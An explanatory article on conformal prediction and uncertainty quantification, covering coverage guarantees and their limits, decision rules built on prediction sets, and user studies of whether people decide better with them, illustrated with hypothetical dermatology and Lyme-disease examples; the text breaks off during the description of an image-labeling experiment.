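# Uncertainty quantification for AI alone and for joint human-AI decisions

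## What does uncertainty quantification promise for a model working alone?

Uncertainty quantification, a field of statistics and machine learning, measures how reliable a prediction is. A weather service does this when it gives a chance of rain. An image classifier can do it by giving a probability for each possible label, or a short list of labels that contains the right one at a known rate. Most methods are designed for a model that makes decisions alone. In medicine, law and finance, however, a person usually makes the decision after seeing the model's output, and often has information about the case that the model lacks.

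*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a telehealth doctor who judges a skin condition from a photograph and a computer vision model's predictions. Suppose she sees three diagnoses, melanoma, ordinary mole and benign keratosis (a harmless scaly growth), labeled "95%". She might think that the first diagnosis is 95% likely, that this patient has a 95% chance of having one of the three, or that lists like this contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients. With the standard methods, only the last reading is correct, and whether it holds depends on where the patients come from.

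### Calibrated probabilities and coverage

Probabilities are calibrated when events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. If a model assigns melanoma a probability of 0.3 on 200 photographs, about 60 of those photographs should turn out to show melanoma. Hullman and colleagues point out that this is useful to someone who decides on the prediction alone, because she can treat 30% as the true risk and weigh the harm of a missed cancer against that of an unnecessary referral herself, even if the model's developers would have weighed them differently. A model that gave every patient the clinic's overall melanoma rate would also have a calibrated melanoma probability, but it would be nearly useless because it would not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

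Neural networks do not produce calibrated probabilities by default. The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per label, and a function called softmax rescales these numbers so that they are positive and add up to one. This makes them look like probabilities but does not make them match observed frequencies. Developers can correct them afterwards using held-out data, but making the correction hold for many labels and within many overlapping subgroups takes more data than most projects have.

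A prediction set is a set of possible answers given in place of a single one. Its basic measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Write X for what the model sees of a case, Y for the true answer, C(X) for the set, and α for the error rate the user will accept. Marginal coverage means

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is an average over all cases and over the past data that went into building the set. Conditional coverage is far more demanding. It requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every single value x, that is, the stated rate for each kind of patient separately, down to the last detail the model can see.

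### A threshold from 99 past cases

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, turns any model's scores into prediction sets with guaranteed marginal coverage. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) reduces it to a few lines of code. The method needs a trained model and past cases with known answers that were not used in training. For example, these could be 99 skin photographs with confirmed diagnoses, with a chosen error rate of 10%.

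Each past photograph gets a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits the case according to the model. A simple choice is one minus the softmax value of that answer. The score is 0.08 if the model gave the confirmed diagnosis 0.92, and 0.95 if it gave the confirmed diagnosis only 0.05. The method then sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, rounding up when the product is not a whole number. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, that is the threshold for every new patient.

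For a new photograph with seven possible diagnoses, the model gives a probability of 0.46 to melanoma, 0.27 to a mole, 0.16 to benign keratosis, 0.06 to basal cell carcinoma and 0.05 to the remaining three together. The nonconformity scores of the first four are 0.54, 0.73, 0.84 and 0.94, and the other three score at least 0.95. The set includes every diagnosis that scores 0.85 or lower, so it contains melanoma, mole and benign keratosis. If the model had given a mole 0.90, the set would have contained only that diagnosis.

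For a 95% list, like the one on the doctor's screen, the threshold would be the 95th smallest score, which is higher and lets more diagnoses in. A 95% list also requires at least 19 past cases. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and the only valid list is the full list of seven diagnoses.

### Why ranks are enough

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that past and new cases could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives two common situations that satisfy this assumption, independent draws from one distribution and draws without replacement from a finite pool. The assumption may hold closely enough for next week's patient at the same clinic, but it may well fail for a patient at a clinic with different cameras or a different mix of diseases. The figure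 on the screen is then no longer guaranteed. Some methods relax the assumption by continually adjusting the threshold as true answers come in.

To prove this, suppose we knew the new patient's diagnosis and computed its nonconformity score. There would be 100 scores, 99 old and one new. If the cases are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100.

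Nobody can rank the new score among the hundred, because the true diagnosis is unknown, but the threshold can be set from the old scores alone. The new score is among the 90 smallest of the hundred exactly when at most 89 old scores are below it, which means that it does not exceed the threshold, the 90th smallest old score. The set includes the true diagnosis exactly when its score does not exceed this threshold, so coverage is 90%. The scores of the six wrong diagnoses affect the length of the list but not the coverage.

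The extra 1 in the rank formula keeps coverage from falling below the target. With 100 past cases, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the target. The formula selects the 91st, which gives 90.1%. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past cases. The past cases also need to be new to the model, because a model tends to fit its own training photographs too well, which would make their scores, and hence the threshold, too low.

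The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model gives the confirmed diagnoses high nonconformity scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets longer, but coverage stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that any procedure with marginal coverage for all exchangeable data is a conformal procedure for some choice of score, so no rival approach is as general. The guarantee also holds on real photographs of the kind the doctor sees. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that marginal coverage was reliably at the promised level for five neural networks tested on HAM10K, a collection of images of seven skin conditions.

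The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 past cases that a clinic might have drawn, but an actual clinic draws one set and keeps the resulting threshold. For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the clinic's long-run coverage, a Beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so two clinics using the same method could easily end up with 87% and 93%. With 1,000 past cases, the coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider that many cases enough for most purposes.

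### Four standards for stand-alone methods

Marginal coverage is the first standard for any such method, but it is trivial to meet alone, since a set of all seven diagnoses always contains the right one. So the sets should also be small. They should be smaller for clear photographs and larger for ambiguous ones, so that a set's size indicates how difficult the case is. The guarantee should also need no assumptions about the model, which may be a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse.

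Keeping sets small can conflict with making them grow with difficulty. Using one minus the softmax value as the score gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones more often than necessary. They recommend adaptive prediction sets, which score a diagnosis by adding up the softmax values from the most likely diagnosis down to the one in question. For the photograph above, the scores are 0.46 for melanoma, 0.73 for a mole and 0.89 for benign keratosis. This score reflects how the model spreads its probability over all the diagnoses, which evens out coverage between easy and hard cases but makes the sets somewhat larger. To check whether coverage is even, a developer can group test cases by set size, compute the coverage in each group, and look at the lowest figure.

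The coverage guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, but it guarantees only coverage. It would hold even if the nonconformity scores were random noise. Each of the seven diagnoses would then enter a 90% set nine times out of ten, so the doctor would see 6.3 diagnoses on average, selected independently of the photograph.

A developer can check a method against all four standards without knowing who will read the sets, what that person already knows, or what she will do next.

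### Average coverage and the single patient

Marginal coverage is an average, so coverage can differ greatly between patients. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in one group and 10% in another. Prediction sets that always contain the truth for the larger group and never for the smaller one have 90% marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

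When the groups are few and known in advance, a simple remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each group from that group's own past cases. The rank argument then applies within each group. But at 95%, each group needs at least 19 past cases, and many more for a useful threshold.

Dividing patients into smaller groups until each patient is a group of one fails, even for a finite list of answers, and the proof by Tibshirani and colleagues shows why. Suppose that a method had 90% conditional coverage whatever the distribution of the data. Let x be one photograph from a range so rich that the chance of ever seeing exactly x again is zero. In one possible world, x and everything that resembles it almost always show melanoma. A second world is identical except at x itself, where all seven diagnoses are equally likely. Since x has probability zero, past data look the same in both worlds,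 so the method must treat x the same way in both.

In the world with seven equally likely diagnoses, the set for x must contain a randomly drawn diagnosis with probability at least 0.9. A set of k diagnoses contains a random one with probability k/7, so the average size of the set is at least 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The same bound holds in the world where x is a plain case of melanoma. Showing the full list to a randomly chosen nine patients in ten, and an empty list to the tenth, would achieve the same coverage and average size. Where the answer is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the expected length of the range is infinite, a result that Barber and colleagues trace to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman.

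The proof relies on the requirement that the method work for any distribution. Conditional coverage is possible if we make assumptions about the distribution. The textbook prediction interval for linear regression has exactly the stated coverage at each x, provided the relation is linear and the errors are normally distributed with constant variance. A weaker assumption, that similar patients have similar outcomes, gives conditional coverage in the limit as the sample grows. But these assumptions are about the disease and the patients, and past cases alone cannot establish them.

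Barber and colleagues studied an intermediate guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. Marginal coverage of 99.5% would guarantee this, because even if all the errors fell in one subgroup containing 10% of patients, they would affect only 5% of that subgroup. But sets with 99.5% coverage tend to be very wide, and their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better without assumptions. Useful sets are possible when coverage has to hold only for a restricted family of subgroups, such as groups of patients who resemble a given patient by some fixed measure.

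People often misread "95%" as a statement about the particular set in front of them. Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that describe split conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty, and they compare this to the familiar mistake, made even by researchers, of taking the 95% in a confidence interval to describe the particular interval at hand. Suppose 80% of patients get a list with one diagnosis, which is right 98% of the time, and 20% get a longer list, which contains the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Coverage over all patients is then 95%. For a doctor looking at a list of three diagnoses, however, the figure is 83%, and the patient's age or history may raise or lower it. The 95% is the share of lists that contain the right diagnosis over many patients from the population that supplied the past cases. It also doesn't show which of the three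 diagnoses is most likely.

### When a person joins the decision

A doctor compares the list with the photograph and with what the patient has told her, and then decides, so the coverage of the list does not determine how often she will be right.

Researchers have studied four ways for a person and an AI to share a decision. In the most familiar, the AI shows a prediction set or a probability, which the person may follow or ignore. A second, stricter design requires the person to choose an answer from the AI's set. In a third, the person first lists the answers they consider plausible, and the AI removes some and adds others. In the fourth, called deferral, a rule assigns each case to either the person or the AI to decide alone.

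The four standards give little guidance on which of these arrangements to prefer, or on what a good set would look like in any of them. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (October 2025), Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues observe that research has largely dealt with AI systems in isolation. They ask what the principles of uncertainty quantification should be when a human and an AI are both involved, and propose two requirements for the case where the AI refines a person's set.

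## How does a prediction set turn into a decision?

A patient sends a telehealth doctor a photograph of a round rash. It is probably harmless, but it could be an early sign of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that antibiotics cure. The doctor can prescribe antibiotics now or wait to see how the rash develops. Suppose that, on a common scale, waiting scores 10 if the rash is harmless and −20 if it is Lyme disease, while treating scores 4 if it is harmless and 8 if it is Lyme disease.

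If the screen shows calibrated probabilities of 0.95 for a benign rash and 0.05 for Lyme disease, she can compute the average value of each option. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 and treating is worth 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 8 = 4.2, so she should wait. Waiting is the better choice until the probability of Lyme disease exceeds 6/34, or about 18%.

If the screen shows only the set {benign, Lyme disease}, she cannot compute averages, because the set does not show which diagnosis is more likely. She could instead use the max-min rule, which means choosing the action whose minimum payoff over the set is largest. The worst result of waiting is −20 and the worst result of treating is 4, so she would treat, which reverses the earlier decision for the same patient.

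A risk-neutral person cares only about average utility, where utility is the value of an outcome. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) cites an older result that a risk-neutral person who has only a calibrated forecast to go on cannot do better, on average, than to act as if it were correct. She has no comparable rule for acting on a prediction set.

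### Five ways to use the same set

Hullman and colleagues formalize several strategies a person might follow when shown a prediction set. These strategies can lead to different decisions about the rash.

The ideal strategy is to update on the set. A doctor might know from experience that, among patients for whom the screen showed {benign, Lyme disease}, 12% had Lyme disease. She would then wait, but she would treat if the figure were 25%. She would not use the coverage rate on the label directly. Hullman and colleagues use this strategy as a benchmark for the best anyone could do with the sets alone. It is hard to follow in practice because seven possible diagnoses allow 127 different non-empty sets, and she would need a track record for each. A doctor who knew exactly how photographs relate to diagnoses would do better and would not need the set.

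A second doctor might form her own view first and then revise it using the set. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, she initially gives three possible states probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. She then sees a 95% set that contains only the last two. She keeps their two-to-one ratio but scales them to add up to 95%, which gives about 63% and 32%, and assigns the remaining 5% to the state that the set left out. This seems sensible, but it treats the 95% coverage, which is an average over all sets, as the probability that this particular set contains the true state. It also assumes that the possible sets don't overlap, but conformal sets can. In a variant, she also moves some probability to answers that resemble those in the set.

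The simplest approach is to consider every member of the set equally likely. Lyme disease then has a probability of one half, so the expected value is −5 for waiting and 6 for treating, and this doctor treats. But her decision depends on how finely the developers divided the diagnoses. If the set named five benign conditions instead of one, Lyme disease would get a probability of one sixth, and she would wait.

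A busy doctor might use the set to decide which diseases to focus on. Economists model this as rational inattention, in which a person maximizes her payoff minus the mental effort of reducing her uncertainty. The set saves the doctor from considering every skin disease, so she can spend her time telling Lyme disease from a harmless rash. Finally, a cautious doctor might use the max-min rule, which picks the action with the best worst-case outcome across the diseases in the set.

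Updating on the set is at least as good on average as any of the other strategies that use only the set, and those strategies can be worse than having no set. If 5% of patients with a rash had Lyme disease and the screen showed {benign, Lyme disease} for every patient with a rash, a doctor without the screen would wait and average 8.5, while a doctor who split her probability evenly between the two diagnoses would treat everybody and average 4.2.

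### What a signal is worth

Hullman and colleagues give two reasons not to judge whether prediction sets help by counting how often people's final diagnoses are right. First, a judgment that was sound given the available information can still turn out wrong by chance. A doctor may correctly conclude from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, and the patient may still have psoriasis. Second, the count ignores that some errors do more harm than others. With a 25% chance of Lyme disease, a doctor who waits is right for three patients in four, but waiting is worth only 2.5 on average, while treating is worth 5.

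They propose to measure how much a signal could improve the decisions of an ideal user. Let L(a, S) be the loss from action a when the true state is S. Without a signal, the ideal user knows only the overall frequencies and has to choose one action for everyone, with expected loss R∅. With a signal V, she updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule for each case and picks the action with the lowest expected loss, which brings the average loss to R. The value of the information is the difference,

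Δ = R∅ − R.

In a hypothetical clinic, 10% of patients with a rash have Lyme disease. The screen shows {benign} for 80% of these patients, of whom 2.5% have Lyme disease. It shows {benign, Lyme disease} for the other 20%, of whom 40% have Lyme disease. Coverage is 98%. The model's calibrated probabilities would split the second group into halves, one with a 10% risk of Lyme disease and one with a 70% risk.

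| What the ideal doctor knows | Average payoff per patient | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rate of 10% | 7.00 | – |
| The prediction set | 8.52 | 1.52 |
| The calibrated probability | 8.78 | 1.78 |
| The true diagnosis | 9.80 | 2.80 |

The set is less useful than the probability because it does not distinguish a 10% risk from a 70% risk. When a method computes its sets from the model's probabilities, an ideal user never does better with the set than with the probabilities. Actual doctors may handle one of the displays badly, so this does not settle which is better for them. The measure gives how much decisions could improve, but a person may achieve only part of that improvement or even decide worse than before. The measure also has to change if the doctor knows something about the patient that the model does not.

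### A floor that holds with high probability

Kiyani and colleagues make the strongest case for prediction sets by changing the decision maker's goal. Their decision maker wants a floor, a level of utility that she will reach with high probability. For one patient with known probabilities, an action's floor at error rate α is the largest utility that the action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. In finance, this quantity is called value at risk.

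If the chance of Lyme disease is 5% and α = 5%, the doctor can disregard the disease. Waiting then has a floor of 10 and treating a floor of 4, so she waits. With α = 1%, she can't disregard it, so the floor of waiting drops to −20 and she treats. The choice of α can therefore change the decision even when the patient and the payoffs stay the same.

As with marginal coverage, Kiyani and colleagues average over patients. Let a(X) be the action, u(a, y) its utility when the true answer is y, and ν(X) the floor for this patient, which they call a utility certificate. The problem is to

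maximize E[ν(X)] subject to P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

They prove two results about the max-min rule. The first assumes that the decision maker knows only the sets and the fact that their marginal coverage is at least 1 − α, with α below one half. In that case, no rule for turning sets into actions gives a higher average floor than max-min under the least favorable distribution consistent with this coverage.

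The second result is that the best sets, combined with the max-min rule, achieve exactly the same average floor as the best possible policy designed with full knowledge of the distribution. This is more surprising than the first result, because one would expect some loss from reducing everything known about a patient to a set.

Any policy with a valid floor defines a prediction set for each patient, made up of the diagnoses for which the policy's action has a payoff of at least the floor. The true diagnosis is in this set exactly when the floor holds, so coverage is at least 1 − α. The action's worst payoff over the set is no lower than the floor, so the max-min action's worst payoff is also at least the floor. Conversely, if any sets have the required coverage, the max-min action's worst payoff over each set is a valid floor, because the actual payoff is at least that high whenever the set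 contains the true diagnosis.

The best sets depend on the payoffs and on the true probabilities, so the theorem does not show that every valid set leads to the best decision. Since nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, Kiyani and colleagues offer an algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, that uses a model's probabilities instead and adjusts a single parameter on past cases. If past and new cases are exchangeable, the floor holds at the promised rate however poor the model is, but a poor model leads to a low floor. The user must also be able to write down her utilities.

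### Which answers should go into the set?

The best sets distribute coverage unevenly among patients. In the clinic above, adding Lyme disease to the set always lowers the floor from 10 to 4, because the doctor will then treat. This adds 40 percentage points of coverage for a patient with a 40% risk but only 2.5 points for a patient with a 2.5% risk. At 98% coverage, the best sets therefore include Lyme disease only for the high-risk fifth of patients. Kiyani and colleagues show that, when the features have a continuous distribution, one number, in effect the weight given to coverage relative to the floor, determines the best allocation for the whole population.

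An earlier approach assigns a loss to the prediction set itself, without specifying which action to take. Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, look for sets with the lowest average loss that still have the required coverage. The user supplies the loss function, which could be the price and discomfort of the tests needed to check every diagnosis in the set, or a penalty for mixing diagnoses that need different treatments.

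When the cost is a sum over diagnoses, one family of methods builds it into the nonconformity score. It takes the score used in adaptive prediction sets and adds λ times the total cost of the diagnosis being scored and all more likely diagnoses. A larger λ gives cost more weight. The developer tries several values of λ and keeps the one that gives the lowest-cost sets. The developer must then recompute the threshold on fresh cases, because choosing λ on the old ones breaks exchangeability. When the cost depends on the combination of diagnoses, a second family of methods solves a small optimization problem for each patient.

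In one of the paper's examples, a photograph shows squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The standard method returned nine diagnoses, some benign, some malignant and some not growths at all. The paper's method returned five, all malignant. A doctor can act on the second set more easily because every diagnosis in it calls for an urgent referral. In some of the paper's experiments, the average decision loss of the sets fell by 60–75%.

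But those improvements are in the sets themselves, and nobody measured whether doctors made better decisions with them. A set of related diagnoses is also more persuasive, and it will be more misleading when the correct diagnosis is outside the set. Kiyani and colleagues adapted one of these methods to the max-min rule and found that the sets from their own method gave higher floors.

### The cost of errors outside the set

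A floor doesn't account for how bad the payoff is when the floor fails. In the clinic, the average floor is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, which is higher than the average payoff of 8.52 that patients actually receive. This is possible because the floor fails for the 2% of patients who have untreated Lyme disease, and it would be the same whether their payoff were −20 or −20,000.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, return to average loss and ask what a person should do if coverage is all she knows. They imagine an opponent who may choose any probabilities that leave at least 1 − α inside the set. The worst expected loss of an action is then

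worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. The best action is the one that makes this sum smallest. With α = 0 it is the max-min choice.

To apply this to the rash, we measure each loss as the shortfall from 10. Waiting loses 0 if the rash is benign and 30 if it is Lyme disease, while treating loses 6 if it is benign and 2 if it is Lyme disease. If the set is {benign} and α is 5%, waiting scores 0 + 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 and treating scores 6, so the doctor waits. If the loss from untreated Lyme disease were ten times as large, waiting would score 15 and she would treat. Under the max-min rule she would wait in both cases, because Lyme disease is not in the set.

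The derivation assumes conditional coverage, but Wang and Dobriban apply the rule to sets with only marginal coverage, so the support for using it in practice comes from experiments.

One of these experiments came from Kiyani and colleagues. It used chest X-rays of four kinds: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. For each patient, the methods chose among no action, antibiotics, quarantine and more tests. In the original version, a risk-neutral policy with calibrated probabilities had the highest average utility but chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 2% reduced this share to less than 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%.

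This trade-off looks favorable partly because of the payoffs. The payoff for doing nothing was 10 for a normal patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while the payoffs for more tests were 4 and 8, respectively. Doing nothing therefore has the higher average payoff unless the probability of COVID-19 exceeds 43%. Someone alarmed by the missed cases does not really accept these payoffs, and could correct them while remaining risk-neutral.

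Wang and Dobriban made such a correction by multiplying the losses from severe mismatches by ten. A risk-neutral doctor choosing between doing nothing and ordering more tests would now order tests once the probability of COVID-19 passed about 6%. Under the new losses, Risk-Averse Calibration performed much worse as α grew, while Wang and Dobriban's method remained stable and almost eliminated the critical mistakes. Its average loss was close to that of the risk-neutral policy with calibrated probabilities, so even here the sets did not clearly reduce the average loss. With the original losses, their rule and max-min had performed almost the same when applied to the same standard conformal sets.

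### Guarantees for the action taken

A floor that holds for 90% of patients overall can also fail for most of those who get a particular treatment. Suppose 90% of patients get a drug and 97% of them reach the floor, while the other 10% have surgery and only 27% of them reach it. The overall rate is still 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the floor to hold at the promised rate among the patients who receive each action.

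Part of the original theorem then no longer holds. Good sets still lead to a valid policy, but the best policy may now have a higher average floor than any sets can provide. The difficulty is that the sets determine who has surgery, and coverage must hold among exactly those patients, so changing the sets to improve coverage also changes the group. Zhu and colleagues give an example with a safe default and a specialized action that is excellent for a few easy cases and poor for the rest. A policy designed directly could reserve the specialized action for the easy cases, whereas borderline cases may force a set-based policy to use larger sets or return to the default. In experiments on two real datasets, their method came much closer to the promised rate for each action and kept utility competitive.

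So far, the decision has not affected the true answer. The rash is or is not Lyme disease, whatever the doctor prescribes. But she may also want to predict whether the patient will be well in a month, which depends on the treatment. For this case, Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, use a separate set for each action, containing the plausible outcomes if she takes it. She picks the action whose worst plausible outcome is best.

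Even if each of these sets has 90% coverage, the set for the drug the doctor chooses may have less. Suppose the set for drug A is wrong for one tenth of patients and the set for drug B is wrong for a different tenth. If each set is too optimistic when it is wrong, the doctor will tend to choose the drug whose set is wrong. In the worst case, the set for the chosen drug covers the outcome only 80% of the time. Zheng and Jin require coverage for the outcome of the action that the sets lead her to choose. With this requirement, they recover both of the original results, that max-min is optimal and that the best sets and the best policy are equivalent.

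Their algorithm first fixes a policy, then calibrates the sets on past cases in which the recorded action matches the policy's choice, giving more weight to cases where that action was unlikely. They tested it on a randomized marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, where the decision was whether to send an email and the outcome was a visit to the website. It achieved higher average floors at every error rate tested than Risk-Averse Calibration, which uses one set for both actions. This comparison of floors does not show how much average utility rose.

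Randomization mattered here because the method assumes that past actions depended only on recorded features. Medical records often violate this assumption, since doctors choose treatments partly for reasons they do not write down.

### When is caution worth its price?

Hullman and colleagues consider risk aversion reasonable in some settings where prediction sets attract interest, such as diagnosis and treatment. A doctor may not be able to rank her options by their worst case when she first sees a set, but she can often gather enough information to do so. Caution also has little downside when a mild action, such as another test, is tolerable under every diagnosis in the set.

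For a risk-neutral user, how much the max-min rule loses depends on how likely the worst outcome in the set is. In the clinic above, the rule did as well as the best possible use of the sets, because patients with Lyme disease in their set had a 40% risk of it, well above the 18% at which treatment becomes better. If their risk had been 5%, treating them would have lowered their average payoff by 4.3. Higher coverage makes such losses more common because unlikely diagnoses enter more sets. At 100% coverage, every set would include Lyme disease and the doctor would treat everyone, for an average payoff of 4.4, compared with the 7 she could have averaged without any AI by waiting in every case.

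Kiyani and colleagues measured a trade-off of this kind on film recommendations. The utility of recommending a film was the viewer's rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. With α = 5%, Risk-Averse Calibration recommended 75% fewer films that viewers would rate 1 or 2, but average utility fell by 15%. A few bad films do little harm to someone who receives many recommendations, so a company would need another reason to accept the lower average utility, such as keeping viewers' trust, which these utilities don't include.

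A risk-neutral person might still have a reason to use sets if she does not trust the probabilities. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) gives the example of a storm that would cause damage of 1 unless one pays 0.10 for protection. Protection is worth buying if the chance of a storm is above 10%. Suppose the forecast is 15% but the true chance is 5%. On the paper's scale, needless protection loses 1 and a missed storm loses 9, so following the forecast has an expected loss of 0.95, about twice the 0.45 for doing nothing.

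One method handles decisions made one after another, with the true outcome known after each. It forms several candidate sets and chooses an action for each, using estimates of how likely each outcome outside the set is. It corrects these estimates as it observes outcomes, then selects the candidate whose action has the lowest estimated loss. It also adjusts the threshold after every outcome. Over T decisions, the share of sets that contain the true outcome approaches the target with an error proportional to 1/T, even if the data change arbitrarily. The method does not guarantee low losses in the same way, because they depend on how accurate the estimates are.

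Wang and colleagues tested the method on electricity prices, consumer complaints, air quality in Beijing and floods on the Mississippi. When a missed event counted nine times as much as a false alarm, the method had the lowest average loss on all four. The largest gain over trusting the probabilities was on electricity prices, where average loss fell from 0.094 to 0.055. The model had predicted price spikes 4.2% of the time, but they occurred only 1.8% of the time.

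Most of this gain did not require sets. A rival method that used past errors to correct the predicted loss of each action, without forming sets, reached 0.061. A standard method that adjusts its sets over time, combined with Wang and Dobriban's rule, did worse than trusting the probabilities on three of the four datasets, with a loss of 0.138 on electricity prices. Trusting the probabilities was also slightly better than the new method on the Beijing data when the loss from a missed event was only three times the loss from a false alarm.

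## Do people decide better when an AI shows its uncertainty?

Seeing a prediction set can't make an ideal user's decisions worse, because she can always ignore it, but a real person may misread it, trust it too much or tire of a long list. So researchers randomly assign people to different displays, give them the same kinds of cases and count the correct answers. This count treats all errors alike, which is reasonable for naming an object in a photograph but less so for a diagnosis.

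### Three answers or as many as the model needs

The strongest evidence for conformal sets comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). They preregistered their trial, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and recruited 450 people online. Some participants named everyday objects in photos taken from awkward angles and shown for only 0.22 seconds. Others labelled a Reddit comment with one of ten emotions. The rest chose one of 20 categories, such as athlete or political party, for a name highlighted in a Wikipedia sentence.

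In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. Neither display showed the model's probabilities or which answer the model ranked first. Both gave a coverage rate but described it as the probability that this particular list contained the correct answer, which is the misreading that Hullman and colleagues warn about. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, so they could also judge the lists from experience.

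Cresswell and colleagues wanted to compare displays with the same coverage, so they measured how often the three-answer lists contained the correct answer in past cases and used that rate as the target coverage for the conformal sets. The last three rows of the table give Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy across people.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
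|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Coverage of three-answer lists | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Coverage of conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Accuracy of the model's first choice | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Three-answer lists against no help (d) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conformal sets against no help (d) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal sets against three-answer lists (d) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

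People shown conformal sets did best in all three tasks, and every difference in the table except the 0.3 was statistically significant. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people shown three-answer lists, so an effect of 0.4 is about 4 percentage points. Better coverage cannot explain this gain, because the conformal sets in that task included the correct answer slightly less often than the lists did.

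The sets did not reliably save time. People with conformal sets had the lowest average response time in the object and name tasks, but the difference was significant only in the name task, where it was large (d = 0.9 against both other groups). In the emotion task, people without help were fastest. Reading a list takes time, which can cancel out the time saved by considering fewer answers.

Cresswell and colleagues departed from their published plan by using a simpler statistical test and by replacing one dataset because it contained many non-English sentences. Neither change is likely to have produced an advantage that appears in all three tasks.

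### Does the gain come from shorter lists?

The conformal sets contained fewer than three answers on average, and their size also showed how unsure the model was. Either property could explain the result.

The researchers gave 50 additional people longer conformal sets in the emotion task, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49. The length of these sets still varied with the model's uncertainty, but accuracy fell 2.2 points to 56.9%, only 1.5 points above the three-answer lists. People did about as well as before on sets of any given length. Average accuracy fell because fewer sets contained a single answer, and people were most accurate on those. This suggests that short lists matter more than the signal of uncertainty. But each average accuracy has a standard error of more than one percentage point, so the fall could be due to chance, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

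In all three tasks, conformal sets also had their largest advantage over the other displays when they contained a single answer. Such a set is both the shortest useful list and the clearest sign of confidence, so this finding fits both explanations. A trial could separate them by showing one group the model's first choice in every case and another group the same choice marked "sure" or "unsure".

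Such a trial would also show whether people need a list at all. In the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 8 percentage points more often than people with conformal sets were, and it was also more accurate than they were in the name task. In both tasks, people would have done better by always copying the model's first choice, if the screen had shown it. In the object task, however, people without help were more accurate than the model, and people with conformal sets were more accurate than either, a result called complementarity.

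Even in the object task, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help on objects that the model recognized poorly, such as bandages, batteries and blankets. Cresswell and colleagues also repeated the task with a weaker model, whose first choice was right 61.1% of the time. Using the stronger model instead improved people's accuracy much more with conformal sets than with three-answer lists, mainly because the stronger model produced more sets with a single answer.

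### Ordinary and corrupted photographs

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people online for *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* and split them evenly between four conditions: no help, the model's first choice, its ten most likely choices, and a 95% conformal set. The first-choice and ten-choice displays showed softmax values as probabilities. The conformal sets showed no probabilities but listed the answers in order of the model's confidence.

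Participants had a search tool to help them find the right label among 1,000, and they earned 25 cents for each correct answer. Each person labeled 16 photographs. Four were ordinary, and the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to the other twelve. The coverage guarantee did not apply to the corrupted photographs because they were not exchangeable with the past cases.

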